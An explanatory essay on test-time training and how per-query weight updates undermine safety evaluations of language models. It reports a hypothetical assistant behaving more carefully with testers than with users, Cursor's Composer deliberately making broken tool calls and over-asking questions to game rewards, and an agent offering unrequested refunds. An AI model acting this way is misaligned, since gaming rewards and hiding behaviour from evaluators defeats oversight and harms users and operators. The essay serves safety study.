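# Safety implications of AI models whose weights change for each query

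## How a model can change its weights to answer one query

Test-time training adjusts a language model's weights to suit each query. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how a neural network turns input into output. Ordinarily a developer trains a model, tests it, and then uses the same stored weights to answer every user. Under test-time training, the system first adjusts some of the weights on material that arrives with the query, such as the question itself, a document or a few worked examples, and then uses the adjusted weights to write the answer. The adjusted version may exist for a few seconds. Developers check the stored weights for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before release, so it is unclear how much those checks reveal about the adjusted version.

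The name "test-time training" comes from the usual division of a model's life into a training phase, when its weights change, and a test phase, when they stay fixed and the model handles new inputs. The first paper on the method, *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), trained an image-recognition model during the test phase. Its standard version took ten small training steps on each new image before classifying it. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) defines test-time training as any training that "formulates a potentially different learning problem based on each individual test instance". The paper compares this to a commute, in which the drive to work is both this morning's task and practice for tomorrow's drive.

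### Weights, gradient steps and adapters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The symbol θ stands for all the weights together. Training looks for values of θ that make the predictions good, and uses a loss L, which measures how bad the current predictions are. The usual loss for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token predicted with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one predicted with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

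The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η∇L

Here η, the learning rate, scales the step. Take a toy model with a single weight that predicts y as θ times x, and let the loss be the squared error. If θ is 2 and the training example is x = 1, y = 3, the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. With η = 0.1, the step gives θ′ = 2.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. Ordinary training updates billions of weights this way, many times, on enormous amounts of text, while test-time training takes only a few steps, sometimes just one, on very little text. The formula includes only the loss on the current data, so it has no term for preserving the model's other abilities.

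Updating all the weights for every query takes a lot of computation, so many systems freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W, so the network computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, B and A hold about 65,000 in total, and the system can swap them in and out quickly.

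Late in development, safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns people's preferences between pairs of answers into a training signal. Companies often put separate filters around a model, but the refusals learned in safety training depend on θ, the same weights the model uses to translate a letter or fix a bug. Updating θ can therefore change the refusals too.

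### One query from start to finish

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, write the whole operation as

θ′ = T(θ, D; λ)

The base model is the model with its released, stored weights θ. The adaptation procedure T computes new weights θ′ from θ, the adaptation data D (whatever the update learns from), and the settings λ, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. The model with weights θ′ is the adapted model.

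Suppose a tenant pastes in a forty-page lease and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent before the term ends. In the simplest scheme, the whole prompt, lease and question together, serves as D. The server computes the base model's loss on that text, calculates the gradient, takes a step, and repeats this a few times. Antonelli and colleagues tried one, two, five and ten steps. The resulting weights, θ′, are slightly better than θ at predicting the wording of this lease. A different lease, or even just a different learning rate, would produce a different θ′. The adapted model then answers the prompt. When the answer is complete, the server discards θ′ and restores θ, so the next user's query starts from the same weights as the tenant's. Resetting after each answer is standard practice in this literature, although some systems keep their updates for longer.

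### The kinds of adaptation

The simplest data for adapting a model is the prompt itself. Each token is the correct continuation of the tokens before it, so no one has to label the data, and researchers call this kind of training self-supervised. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tests it on open models with 1.7 to 27 billion weights. The system processes a document in chunks. For each chunk, the model predicts the text from a window of about 2,000 tokens, and the system takes one gradient step on the loss before moving to the next chunk. The system updates only certain matrices in the later layers and resets them to their original values at the end of each document.

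A user can also supply a few worked examples, each pairing an input with the desired output, and the update then lowers the summed loss over the pairs. This suits tasks whose rule is easier to show than to state. The standard case is the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a few solved grids illustrate a hidden rule. Earlier work that Antonelli and colleagues cite found that temporary updates helped considerably on these puzzles. Instead of relying on the user for examples, a system can search a collection for texts that resemble the query and train on those.

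Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct answer in advance, only a way to score attempts. The model samples several answers to the query, a reward signal scores them (for example, by running the code in a programming task), and the update makes the better-scoring answers more probable. The model therefore trains on text it wrote itself, and its weights change while it is still working on the answer. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He et al., 2026) shows that a model can also edit its own weights without using gradients.

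In another design, a second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the adapter. It is trained beforehand to turn an input directly into LoRA matrices, so the system takes no gradient steps when the query arrives. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* presents two hypernetworks, one that takes a document as input and one that takes a task description. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes one that generates a separate update for each query. It can also sample several updates for the same query, producing slightly different models that each attempt an answer. Across model families, this performed about as well as the more common method of sampling several answers from one model, and often better. The formula θ′ = T(θ, D; λ) still applies, but T now includes the hypernetwork's weights, so predicting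 θ′ requires studying both networks.

The remaining kind builds the updating into the network's layers. These layers have fast weights, which change as text passes through, alongside slow weights, which stay fixed. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, describe a version from ByteDance and Peking University that needs no new layers at all. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention layers, which carry information between tokens, with blocks known as MLPs, which process each token separately. An MLP block turns a token's internal representation into a long vector z and then multiplies z by a final matrix, W_down. In-Place TTT treats W_down as fast weights and freezes the rest of the block. For each chunk of text it first runs the chunk through with the current W_down, and only then updates:

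W_down ← W_down + η V̂ᵀZ

The rows of Z are the chunk's z vectors, and the rows of V̂ are targets that the method computes from the tokens that come next. The product stores associations, so if a certain part number followed the words "replacement valve" on page 2 of a manual, a similar z on page 90 pushes the output towards that part number. Feng and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the vectors for different tokens are nearly at right angles and a repeated token produces a similar z. The score of the correct continuation then rises by at least an amount proportional to the learning rate, while the other scores barely change. When the target is instead the current token, as in earlier designs, the score of the correct continuation hardly rises. The method worked best with chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens.

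In-Place TTT counts every chunk equally in the update. Wu and Guo (2026) argue in *Select-TTT* that irrelevant passages then dilute the relevant ones, so their variant scales each chunk's update by its relevance to the user's question. Two users who load the same manual but ask different questions would end up with different fast weights.

Developers usually train models that have these layers with the updating switched on. VentureBeat says that one such model was trained with two nested loops. The inner loop makes small temporary updates while predicting a stream of text, as the model will do in use, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that those updates work better. The methods that take gradient steps on an ordinary model do not include this training, and *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* presents its results as the baseline without it.

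Papers differ on what counts as a change to the weights. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) reserves θ for the slow weights and treats the fast ones as a memory state, so in its terms θ stays fixed while the model runs. *Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta AI, uses a wider definition that includes changes to weights, adapters or a memory module, before or during the answer. The wider definition makes more sense for safety questions, because in all these cases the numbers that compute the answer differ from the numbers in storage, and θ′ can stand for any of them.

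### Why developers want it

Much of the appeal of fast weights is that they help with long inputs. An ordinary model can use new material only through in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by text in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Attention compares tokens with one another, so the computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the input's length, and the model's context window limits the total length. Fast weights compress earlier tokens into a matrix of fixed size. Models usually become slower and less accurate as the context grows, but DeepLearning.AI's article *Learning Long Context at Inference* reports that TTT-E2E, a system by Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues, kept both its loss and its response time stable up to 128,000 tokens. Feng and colleagues report gains up to the same length for a model with 4 billion weights, after extra training that took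 fairly little compute.

Another hope is to build models that keep learning. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* points out that even if a developer updates a conventional model regularly, the model is the same for every user and problem at any given moment, whereas each person learns during their own life.

Updating the weights for each query takes extra computation. The 2019 paper put the slowdown at twice the batch size times the number of steps, where the batch is the set of altered copies of the image used in each step. It suggested skipping the update for inputs on which the self-supervised loss was already low, which were roughly 80% of its test images. A system that did this would answer some queries with the base model and others with an adapted model.

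### Two measures of harm

Studies of whether a model still refuses harmful requests after an update mostly use two measures. Researchers give the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and a judge, usually another language model, rates each answer as harmful or not. The harmful-answer rate is the share of answers rated harmful. The papers call it attack success rate (ASR), even when nobody is attacking the model. The any-of-ten rate (ASR@10) is the share of requests for which at least one of ten sampled answers is rated harmful.

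The harmful-answer rate and the any-of-ten rate can differ widely. Antonelli and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 50 requests, or 500 answers in all. If ten of those answers were harmful, the harmful-answer rate would be 2%. The any-of-ten rate would also be 2% if all ten answered the same request, but 20% if they answered ten different requests. Antonelli and colleagues stress the any-of-ten rate because a single harmful answer counts as a failure and a persistent user can ask again. With 50 requests, though, each request changes that rate by two percentage points, so small differences mean little.

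The judge can also wrongly rate broken answers from updated models as harmful. Too much training on a tiny amount of text can make a model repeat phrases or produce gibberish, sometimes after a cheerful agreement to help. Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken answers of this kind to 300 that people had already labelled. The judge rated all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. They added a second check for whether an answer has any real content, which raised accuracy to 92.3%, and their published rates count only answers that are both meaningful and harmful. Rates from studies without such a check may be too high.

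### How far it is in use

The adaptation most people use today leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al.) describes in-context learning and memory features as already in wide use, and weight changes after deployment as still under research. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences. Features like these store text and feed it back to the model.

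In May 2026 Antonelli and colleagues wrote that no dedicated commercial interface for test-time training existed, and that researchers had turned to fine-tuning services instead. They used Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab that trains LoRA adapters on a customer's data and lets the customer choose the learning rate, adapter size and number of steps. A customer who trains an adapter on a single query, samples an answer and then deletes the adapter has in effect done test-time training manually.

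Since then, the market has moved mostly towards more fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (October 2026) still presents Tinker as a way for people to train models on their own knowledge. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* advertises training that customers can start within minutes on shared machines. In *The plural of intelligence*, a newer company, Noeri, promises its business customers AIs that "keep learning from real work", but this is a much weaker claim than saying that weights change with each query.

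The closest thing to a consumer product may be the one that Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, is preparing. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a launch could be close, and the Hebrew version of the article says the company is aiming for models that adapt to their user in real time. That could mean the models change their weights, or only that they have better memory. The company doesn't seem to have released the product by early December.

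So per-query updating appears to remain a research technique that customers can assemble for themselves, though a company could run fast-weight layers inside a product without offering an interface for them. The engineering obstacles are shrinking. Giving each user separate weights used to require serving users one after another or keeping a full copy of the model for each. *RW-TTT* (Yang, 2026) ran eight streams of text, each with its own fast weights, together on one GPU. This was 9.31 times faster than running them one after another and 3.44 times faster than using separate copies in the same memory.

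## The model that was tested and the model that answers

The tenant who asked about the lease got an answer from weights θ′ that existed for a few seconds and that nobody had tested. The developer had tested θ. Whether that matters depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Developers gather their safety evidence on the base weights θ.
2. The user's answer comes from the adapted weights θ′.
3. Evidence about θ carries over to θ′ only if the update preserves the behaviour that the developer tested.
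4. Nobody has shown that updates preserve it in general.

If all this is right, tests of θ alone don't support claims about the deployed system. The adapted model may well refuse everything the base model refused, but those tests can't establish that it does.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split any claim that a system is safe into two assertions. The first is that somebody evaluated a certain configuration and found that it had some property, such as refusing a class of harmful requests. The second is that the system a user now reaches under the same name is that configuration. If the second assertion has no support, they call the claim unbound, even if the evaluation was flawless. In ordinary software, version numbers and hashes provide that support (a hash is a short string computed from a file, which changes if the file does).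 With test-time training, a hash of the stored file would still match the original weights θ even though the updated weights θ′ produced the answers.

### Evaluations that expire

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the problem from a government tester's perspective. An AI safety institute evaluates a model M and writes a report, and the developer then releases M or holds it back. The report is useful because users get the same M that the institute tested. If the model keeps learning from its users, they get M′, then M″, then M‴, none of which the institute evaluated.

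Barez imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities. Over the next six months, it could drift in several ways without anyone attacking it. It could become better at exploiting vulnerabilities than it was when evaluated, through legitimate discussions with security researchers. It could learn from user satisfaction to give in when users object to refusals, since most of those users have a good reason. It could also learn to recognize the formal, systematic style of safety testers and become more careful with them than with everyone else.

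These are thought experiments, and Barez offers no measurements. The erosion of refusals is the most convincing of the three, because the training signal rewards giving in. The last is the hardest to test for, since repeating the old tests wouldn't reveal it. Testing continuously also has a drawback, because the model then learns from the tests.

CodeBot's changes accumulate, whereas the tenant's model returns to θ after every answer, so a report on θ is as accurate after six months as on the first day. Barez's idea that an evaluation has a half-life therefore fits persistent updates, but even a temporary update makes the model that answers different from the one that was tested. His contrast with retrieval also fits persistent updates. He notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a search collection, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.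 After a temporary update, the server discards the changed weights, but the user already has the answer.

Barez suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state, logging what it learned, and separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn. He also wants to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. He says none of these ideas is fully developed. In January 2026 he thought continual learning at scale was still "pretty far by AI timelines" for the leading models. A 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, raises a similar worry about training, since many alignment techniques also assume a single static base model.

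### Developers test more than θ

Some developers test other weights as well as θ. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes a "helpful-only" version, a snapshot from earlier in training that lacks refusal training. Anthropic used it for expert red teaming on chemical and biological weapons, for trials of how much the model helps people with such work, and for automated tests on known weapons. On these tasks, the released model's refusals would have hidden its capabilities. The automated tests on novel weapons used the final model, as did most of the other evaluations in the card. Outside evaluators also receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

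Testing the helpful-only version is useful to a developer who plans to update weights per query. If an update removed every refusal, the adapted model would behave roughly like the helpful-only version, so the helpful-only scores give a fair idea of the worst that lost refusals could do in biology and chemistry. The scores don't cover what the update might add, for instance from a technical document in the adaptation data. They also don't measure how often an adapted model refuses, which is what most users and regulators would want to know.

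OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes "one key flaw" of the usual evaluations: "they study the released version of the model". OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and measured the result. The conference version of the study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2026), reports that the tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and noted that the experiments covered two of the three risk categories OpenAI tracks, leaving out self-improvement.

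Developers have varied in whether they report dangerous-capability test results from before or after adding safety measures. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* found that, around the time of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, OpenAI reported both, Anthropic reported only results from before, and Google, for Gemini 1.5, reported only results from after.

More accurately, developers test θ plus a few variants they choose. Most of these variants are extreme cases, built to find out how badly a modified model could behave. None of the variants described here came from an update procedure that ordinary users would trigger, so testing them doesn't show how the tenant's θ′ behaves. Still, a developer with good worst-case results has less reason to worry about not knowing this.

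### Same weights, different behaviour

The premise that the answer comes from θ′ is true by definition for these systems. But it matters only if a change of weights is special, and a prompt can also change behaviour a great deal while the weights stay fixed. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with the product's extra filters switched off. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message), 94.67% of responses were harmless, compared with 99.53% with the system prompt from claude.ai. The system prompt therefore reduced the share of harmful responses by a factor of about eleven without any change to θ. In longer simulated conversations about child safety, it raised the share that the model handled appropriately throughout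 from 84% to 100%.

Even with the same weights, a model can behave differently when the prompt changes. A critic could therefore object that if an update makes tests of the original weights θ worthless, a new prompt should make them worthless too.

A network with fixed weights is one function from prompts to probabilities of answers, and testers sample it at many prompts. A new system prompt is another input to the same function, so testers can include it, as Anthropic did. Changing the weights to θ′ produces a different function, and test results from the original are at best indirect evidence about it.

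If the server updates only on the prompt, always with the same settings λ, and resets afterwards, the whole pipeline from prompt through update to answer is still a fixed function of the prompt. Testers can sample it like any other, provided they leave the updating on. Testing with the updating off and deploying with it on undermines the evidence. Persistent updates make testing harder, because the answer then also depends on everything the model learned earlier.

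### The served system is already hard to match to the tested one

Even a company that never changes a model's weights after release may serve something other than what it tested. The answers users receive also depend on system prompts, filters, routing rules that choose which model handles a request, and the hardware and numerical precision used to run the model. The company can change any of these without changing the model's name.

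*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the system that users reach. It audits the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. The standard is a full chain of custody, a term from criminal law for the record of who held a piece of evidence between the scene and the court. None of the 13 met it. The documents did not consistently provide a version label for what the provider evaluated, a version label that users can see through the programming interface (API), or a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows an earlier safety claim.

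The audit also includes four small probes of live systems. One looked at answers that steer a harmful request somewhere safer without refusing it. Another compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, a third compared languages within one deployment, and a fourth repeated the same prompts over 30 days with random sampling turned off. Behaviour could vary in all these respects, but the audit could not trace the variation to a cause because nothing public tied the served system to a tested one. A provider that served exactly the model it tested could still fail the documentation criterion, so the audit establishes only that outsiders can't check whether the two match.

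Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reached the same result in a separate audit of a different sample, covering nine developers and seven hosts. They checked whether each developer's latest public safety evaluation named a unique version, whether that version was still available through the API, and whether the method was clear enough to repeat. No evaluation met all three conditions, although seven of the nine developers published safety figures. OpenAI's forty-page card for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not connect the two sets of names. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

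Model names that look fixed are not much safer to rely on. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026 and collected 69,600 "system fingerprints", codes that OpenAI documents as identifying the backend configuration behind each response. Even the steadiest name, a dated version, returned 37 different fingerprints. A new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean the model behaves differently, and OpenAI has not explained exactly what the code covers.

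*The name is not the model*, a forum study from June 2026, sent the same 100 harmful requests to one Gemini model through two routes. Graders rated 57% of the answers harmful on one route and 12% on the other, and the gap persisted when both routes returned the same dated version label. The study tested only one model through one router, so it shows how large such a gap can be but very little about how common it is. The weights may have been the same on both routes, and a hidden prompt or policy layer may have caused the difference. In an audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), ChatGPT's app tested safer than OpenAI's API, but the app was serving a different model, so the testers couldn't tell whether the app or the model explained the result.

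I think per-query updates add more than a little to the existing problem. The provider of an ordinary system knows what it is serving, and can close the gap between the tested model and the one that answers by publishing version labels and repeating its tests when something changes. With per-query updates, even the provider hasn't tested the updated weights θ′.

### What would carry the evidence over

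Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* works out when passing a test justifies a claim about deployment. Two AI agents can behave identically in every situation the tester can produce, while one of them misbehaves in a situation that arises only in deployment. Both produce the same transcripts in testing, so no analysis of those transcripts can tell them apart. If the situation can occur in testing but is rare, with probability ε per episode, the tester needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε to encounter it. For ε of one in 10,000, about 30,000 episodes give a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

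Liu's result concerns agents in general, but it applies rather directly to test-time training, because testers who leave the updating off never sample any answer from θ′. In Liu's account, tests become certificates only with a bridge between the tested situations and the untested ones. One bridge is to widen the tests, which here means running the updates across the range of prompts and settings that the system will meet. Another is to restrict the system so that its behavior in untested situations can't differ much, for example by limiting which weights may move and then showing that such limited updates don't affect refusals. Evidence from inside the model, such as a check that the refusal mechanism is intact, could also serve if someone trusted the method. More tests of θ are no substitute for a bridge, and *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that input-output tests of a model before an update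 cannot guarantee its alignment afterwards.

The widened tests need a measure of how much an update changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, uses the probability that two versions of a system treat the same request differently:

D = Pr[g(x) ≠ g′(x)]

Here x is a request, and g and g′ give the type of outcome under the old and new versions, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. For per-query updates, g′ would have to use the weights that the update produces for that x. Suppose the base model answers 20 of 1,000 harmful requests. The adapted models also answer 20, but 15 of these are requests that the base model refused. The harmful-answer rate is 2% both times, while D is 3%, because 15 requests moved in each direction. A tester who looked only at the rate would miss all 30 changes. D doesn't count changes of content, so it would stay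 the same if θ and θ′ both answered the tenant but θ′ got the law wrong.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, argues that ordinary evaluations may correlate poorly with behaviour in use, even when the model's weights stay fixed. Testers often pick prompts because they are likely to cause failures, and models sometimes work out that they are being tested. The paper proposes simulating deployment as realistically as possible before release. For a model that adapts to each query, a realistic simulation would have to include the adaptation.

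Some evidence suggests that a property found in one model can persist in its replacement. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models from five providers decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit over 13 months. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, including runs on models that had replaced earlier ones. In the one model still available under its old name, the preference shrank to about four-fifths of its original size. The finding that the bias exists therefore carried over, but the estimate of its size did not. Facchini's explanation is that the whole class of models shares this bias, perhaps because they train on similar data, whereas an audit's figures apply only to the model tested.

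Refusals seem less likely to persist through weight updates. Developers can produce versions of the same model that rarely refuse, such as the helpful-only snapshots. Antonelli and colleagues found that refusals can weaken after the model updates on the prompt, so for this property the fourth premise is supported by direct evidence as well as by the lack of proof that it persists.

### Three hard cases of "the same model"

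Quantisation stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes many of the weights. Hosts usually sell the quantised copy under the original name. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the number format it used. It serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same model at a precision it doesn't disclose. A quantised copy is a different model if a model is defined by its exact weights. Most people would still call it the same model because they assume it behaves almost identically, and a host can test that assumption.

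A new system prompt, by contrast, changes none of the weights, yet in Anthropic's tests the share of harmful responses differed elevenfold. The model is the same artefact, but someone who cares about what users receive would want new tests.

A one-step update, like quantisation, moves the weights only a little, but the direction of the movement matters. Rounding errors point in no particular direction, at least to a first approximation, whereas a gradient step goes exactly where the loss falls fastest. In a model with a billion weights, a random shift of the same length would typically change the loss tens of thousands of times less. A small distance between θ and θ′ is therefore weak reassurance. It isn't proof of trouble either, since the step lowers the loss on the wording of a lease, and its size and direction alone don't show whether it affects refusals.

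A host can test its quantised copy once, and a company can test a new system prompt before switching it on. But one-step updates produce a new θ′ for every query, so testing one θ′ covers only one prompt. Only the starting weights θ and the procedure T stay the same across queries.

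## Temporary and persistent updates

A model starts every query with the same weights only if the server discards each update. The tenant's server did this, so the update was temporary. If the server had kept the new weights for later queries, the update would have been persistent, and a fault in it could have affected the answers given to people who never saw the lease.

### How long an update can last

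The shortest-lived updates usually last for one answer. A server could also keep weights trained on a tenant's lease until the tenant closes the conversation, so that a follow-up question about the deposit needs no new training. It could save those weights with the tenant's account and start from them when the tenant asks more questions next month. Or it could add the change to the weights that serve all users, and the landlord's lawyer would then get answers from a model trained on the tenant's lease.

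Research systems also use updates that last longer than one query but aren't permanent. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) trained a separate adapter for each puzzle by default, and also tried one adapter shared by many puzzles. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason about other people's beliefs, restores the adapter before each question in its main version, while two variants share an adapter within a trial and reset it between trials. The per-question reset also clears the optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes. The optimizer in that study, AdamW, keeps running averages of earlier gradients, so a server that restored the weights but kept those averages would let one user's query influence the next user's update.

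Two formulas mark the ends of the range. If the system resets after every answer, each query x gets

θ′ = T(θ₀, x)

where θ₀ stands for the base weights and the formula leaves out the settings λ. If the system keeps every update, the weights after query number t are

θₜ₊₁ = T(θₜ, xₜ)

If a model's weights are reset after each query, earlier queries don't affect the weights the 500th user gets. If the updates accumulate, those weights depend on all the earlier queries and on their order. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) expresses the resetting case as θ′ = θ + Δθ*, where Δθ* is an adapter fitted to one query, so a reset drops Δθ*.

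*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the 2019 paper that introduced the method, tested both temporary and persistent updates. The standard version discards the updated weights after each image. The online version starts each image from the weights left by the previous one, and takes one step instead of ten. Keeping the updates worked better. On heavily corrupted photographs, the online version was more than three times as accurate as the unadapted model for many types of corruption, and its accuracy was still rising after nearly 50,000 images. The paper attributes part of the gain to the model being free to forget what it no longer needs, and concludes that in this setting "forgetting is not harmful". Forgetting could be harmful in a language model with safety training, because an update could make the model forget its refusals.

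Keeping updates for a long time can also ruin a model. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes image classifiers whose errors build up until they assign every image to the same few classes. Full resets at fixed intervals fix this but erase everything the model learned, so its accuracy drops after each one. Lim and colleagues therefore reset only when predictions start to concentrate in a few classes, and they start with the layers nearest the output. This trigger suits that failure, but it would probably miss a language model that had lost its refusals, because such a model could still write varied, fluent text.

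### What changes and how long it lasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning into three levels by where the system keeps what it learns. At the in-context level, information builds up over a session and disappears when the session ends. At the storage level, the system writes to an external store, such as a memory file, and reads from it in later sessions while the weights stay fixed. At the parameter level, the weights themselves change. A system can combine the levels, and an operator can run storage or weight updates separately for each user or centrally for all users.

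The levels describe what changes but not how long the change lasts, so per-query training with a reset fits them awkwardly. It changes parameters, which puts it at the highest level, yet it carries less from one query to the next than an ordinary chat does. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by an internal state z, which includes its weights and memories, with each output drawn from p(· | z, x). They call a system frozen if z never changes. The tenant's server returns to the same z before every query, so it looks frozen between queries even though its weights change during every answer.

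Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already ships weight updates to all users of its Composer model, though in batches and not per query. It collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the model, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and ships the result as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two bad habits that the model picked up from ordinary use, without any attack on the system. The training had ignored attempts in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor's staff noticed both habits and changed the reward.

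### A thousand queries

Suppose a system handles 1,000 queries and updates the model's weights for each one before answering it. Each update has a 0.1% chance of making the model unsafe, regardless of earlier updates, and an unsafe model stays unsafe until it is reset.

If the server resets after every answer, each query carries only its own 0.1% risk, and the expected number of affected answers over 1,000 queries is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If the server keeps every update, the model is still safe after t updates with probability 0.999ᵗ. After 1,000 updates this is about 0.37, so the model has a 63% chance of being unsafe. Answer t comes from an unsafe model with probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and summing over all 1,000 queries gives about 368 expected affected answers. A server that resets after every 100 queries falls in between.

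| When the server resets | Chance that at least one answer is affected | Chance that the last answer is affected | Expected number of affected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 63% | 0.1% | 1 |
| After every 100 queries | 63% | 9.5% | 49 |
| Never | 63% | 63% | 368 |

The chance that something goes wrong at least once is the same in all three rows, because each server makes 1,000 updates at the same risk. Resetting limits how long a bad update lasts but doesn't make one less likely. If harm is proportional to the number of bad answers, resetting reduces it by a factor of 368 in this example, but it doesn't help if a single bad action is enough to cause the harm, as with an agent that can wire money.

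Runs also vary widely around the average of 368. In 37% of them the accumulating server never has an unsafe model, and in the rest an average of about 580 answers come from an unsafe model.

The evidence points to gradual erosion of safety, so the weakest part of the example is its assumption of a sudden switch from safe to unsafe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let two versions of an open model train themselves on coding tasks for 200 steps and tested them on harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downwards throughout. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, then legal, then programming data and kept each update. A combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Each round of training used 5,000 examples, far more than a per-query update would, so the result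 shows that kept updates can do serious damage but is little evidence of how fast small ones would.

The method of Guo and colleagues also repairs the model. After each round of training, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and, if refusals have fallen by more than 5%, retrains it briefly on safety examples. Together with limits on the updates themselves, this kept the score at 85.2. In the example above, a perfect repair after every 100 queries would give the same 49 affected answers as a reset, but the model would keep what it had learned. A real repair can only respond to failures that the test prompts reveal.

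### What a reset leaves behind

Much of the harm from an agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text, lies outside the weights, since restoring θ doesn't bring back a deleted folder or recall an email. An agent's "one answer" can also be very long. When Yang timed the serving system RW-TTT, the fast weights changed after every 128 tokens. At that rate, an agent that wrote 128,000 tokens would go through 1,000 updates before its first reset, so the bottom row of the table could apply within a single task.

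Text that an adapted model produces can also affect later tasks after the server deletes θ′, because many agents save notes on what worked and read them before starting new tasks. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of such notes with the weights held fixed. They had a coding agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a set of software problems three times and distil strategies from its attempts. With the strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them, and the share of requests on which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The experiment shows that useful-looking notes about ordinary programming can weaken refusals, though it didn't test notes from an adapted model.

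An agent can also learn from its notes to seek good feedback at someone's expense. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how agents store interactions that earned high feedback, then retrieve those that resemble a new task and use them as a guide. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a customer-service agent whose memory linked refunds to happy customers began to offer refunds nobody had requested.

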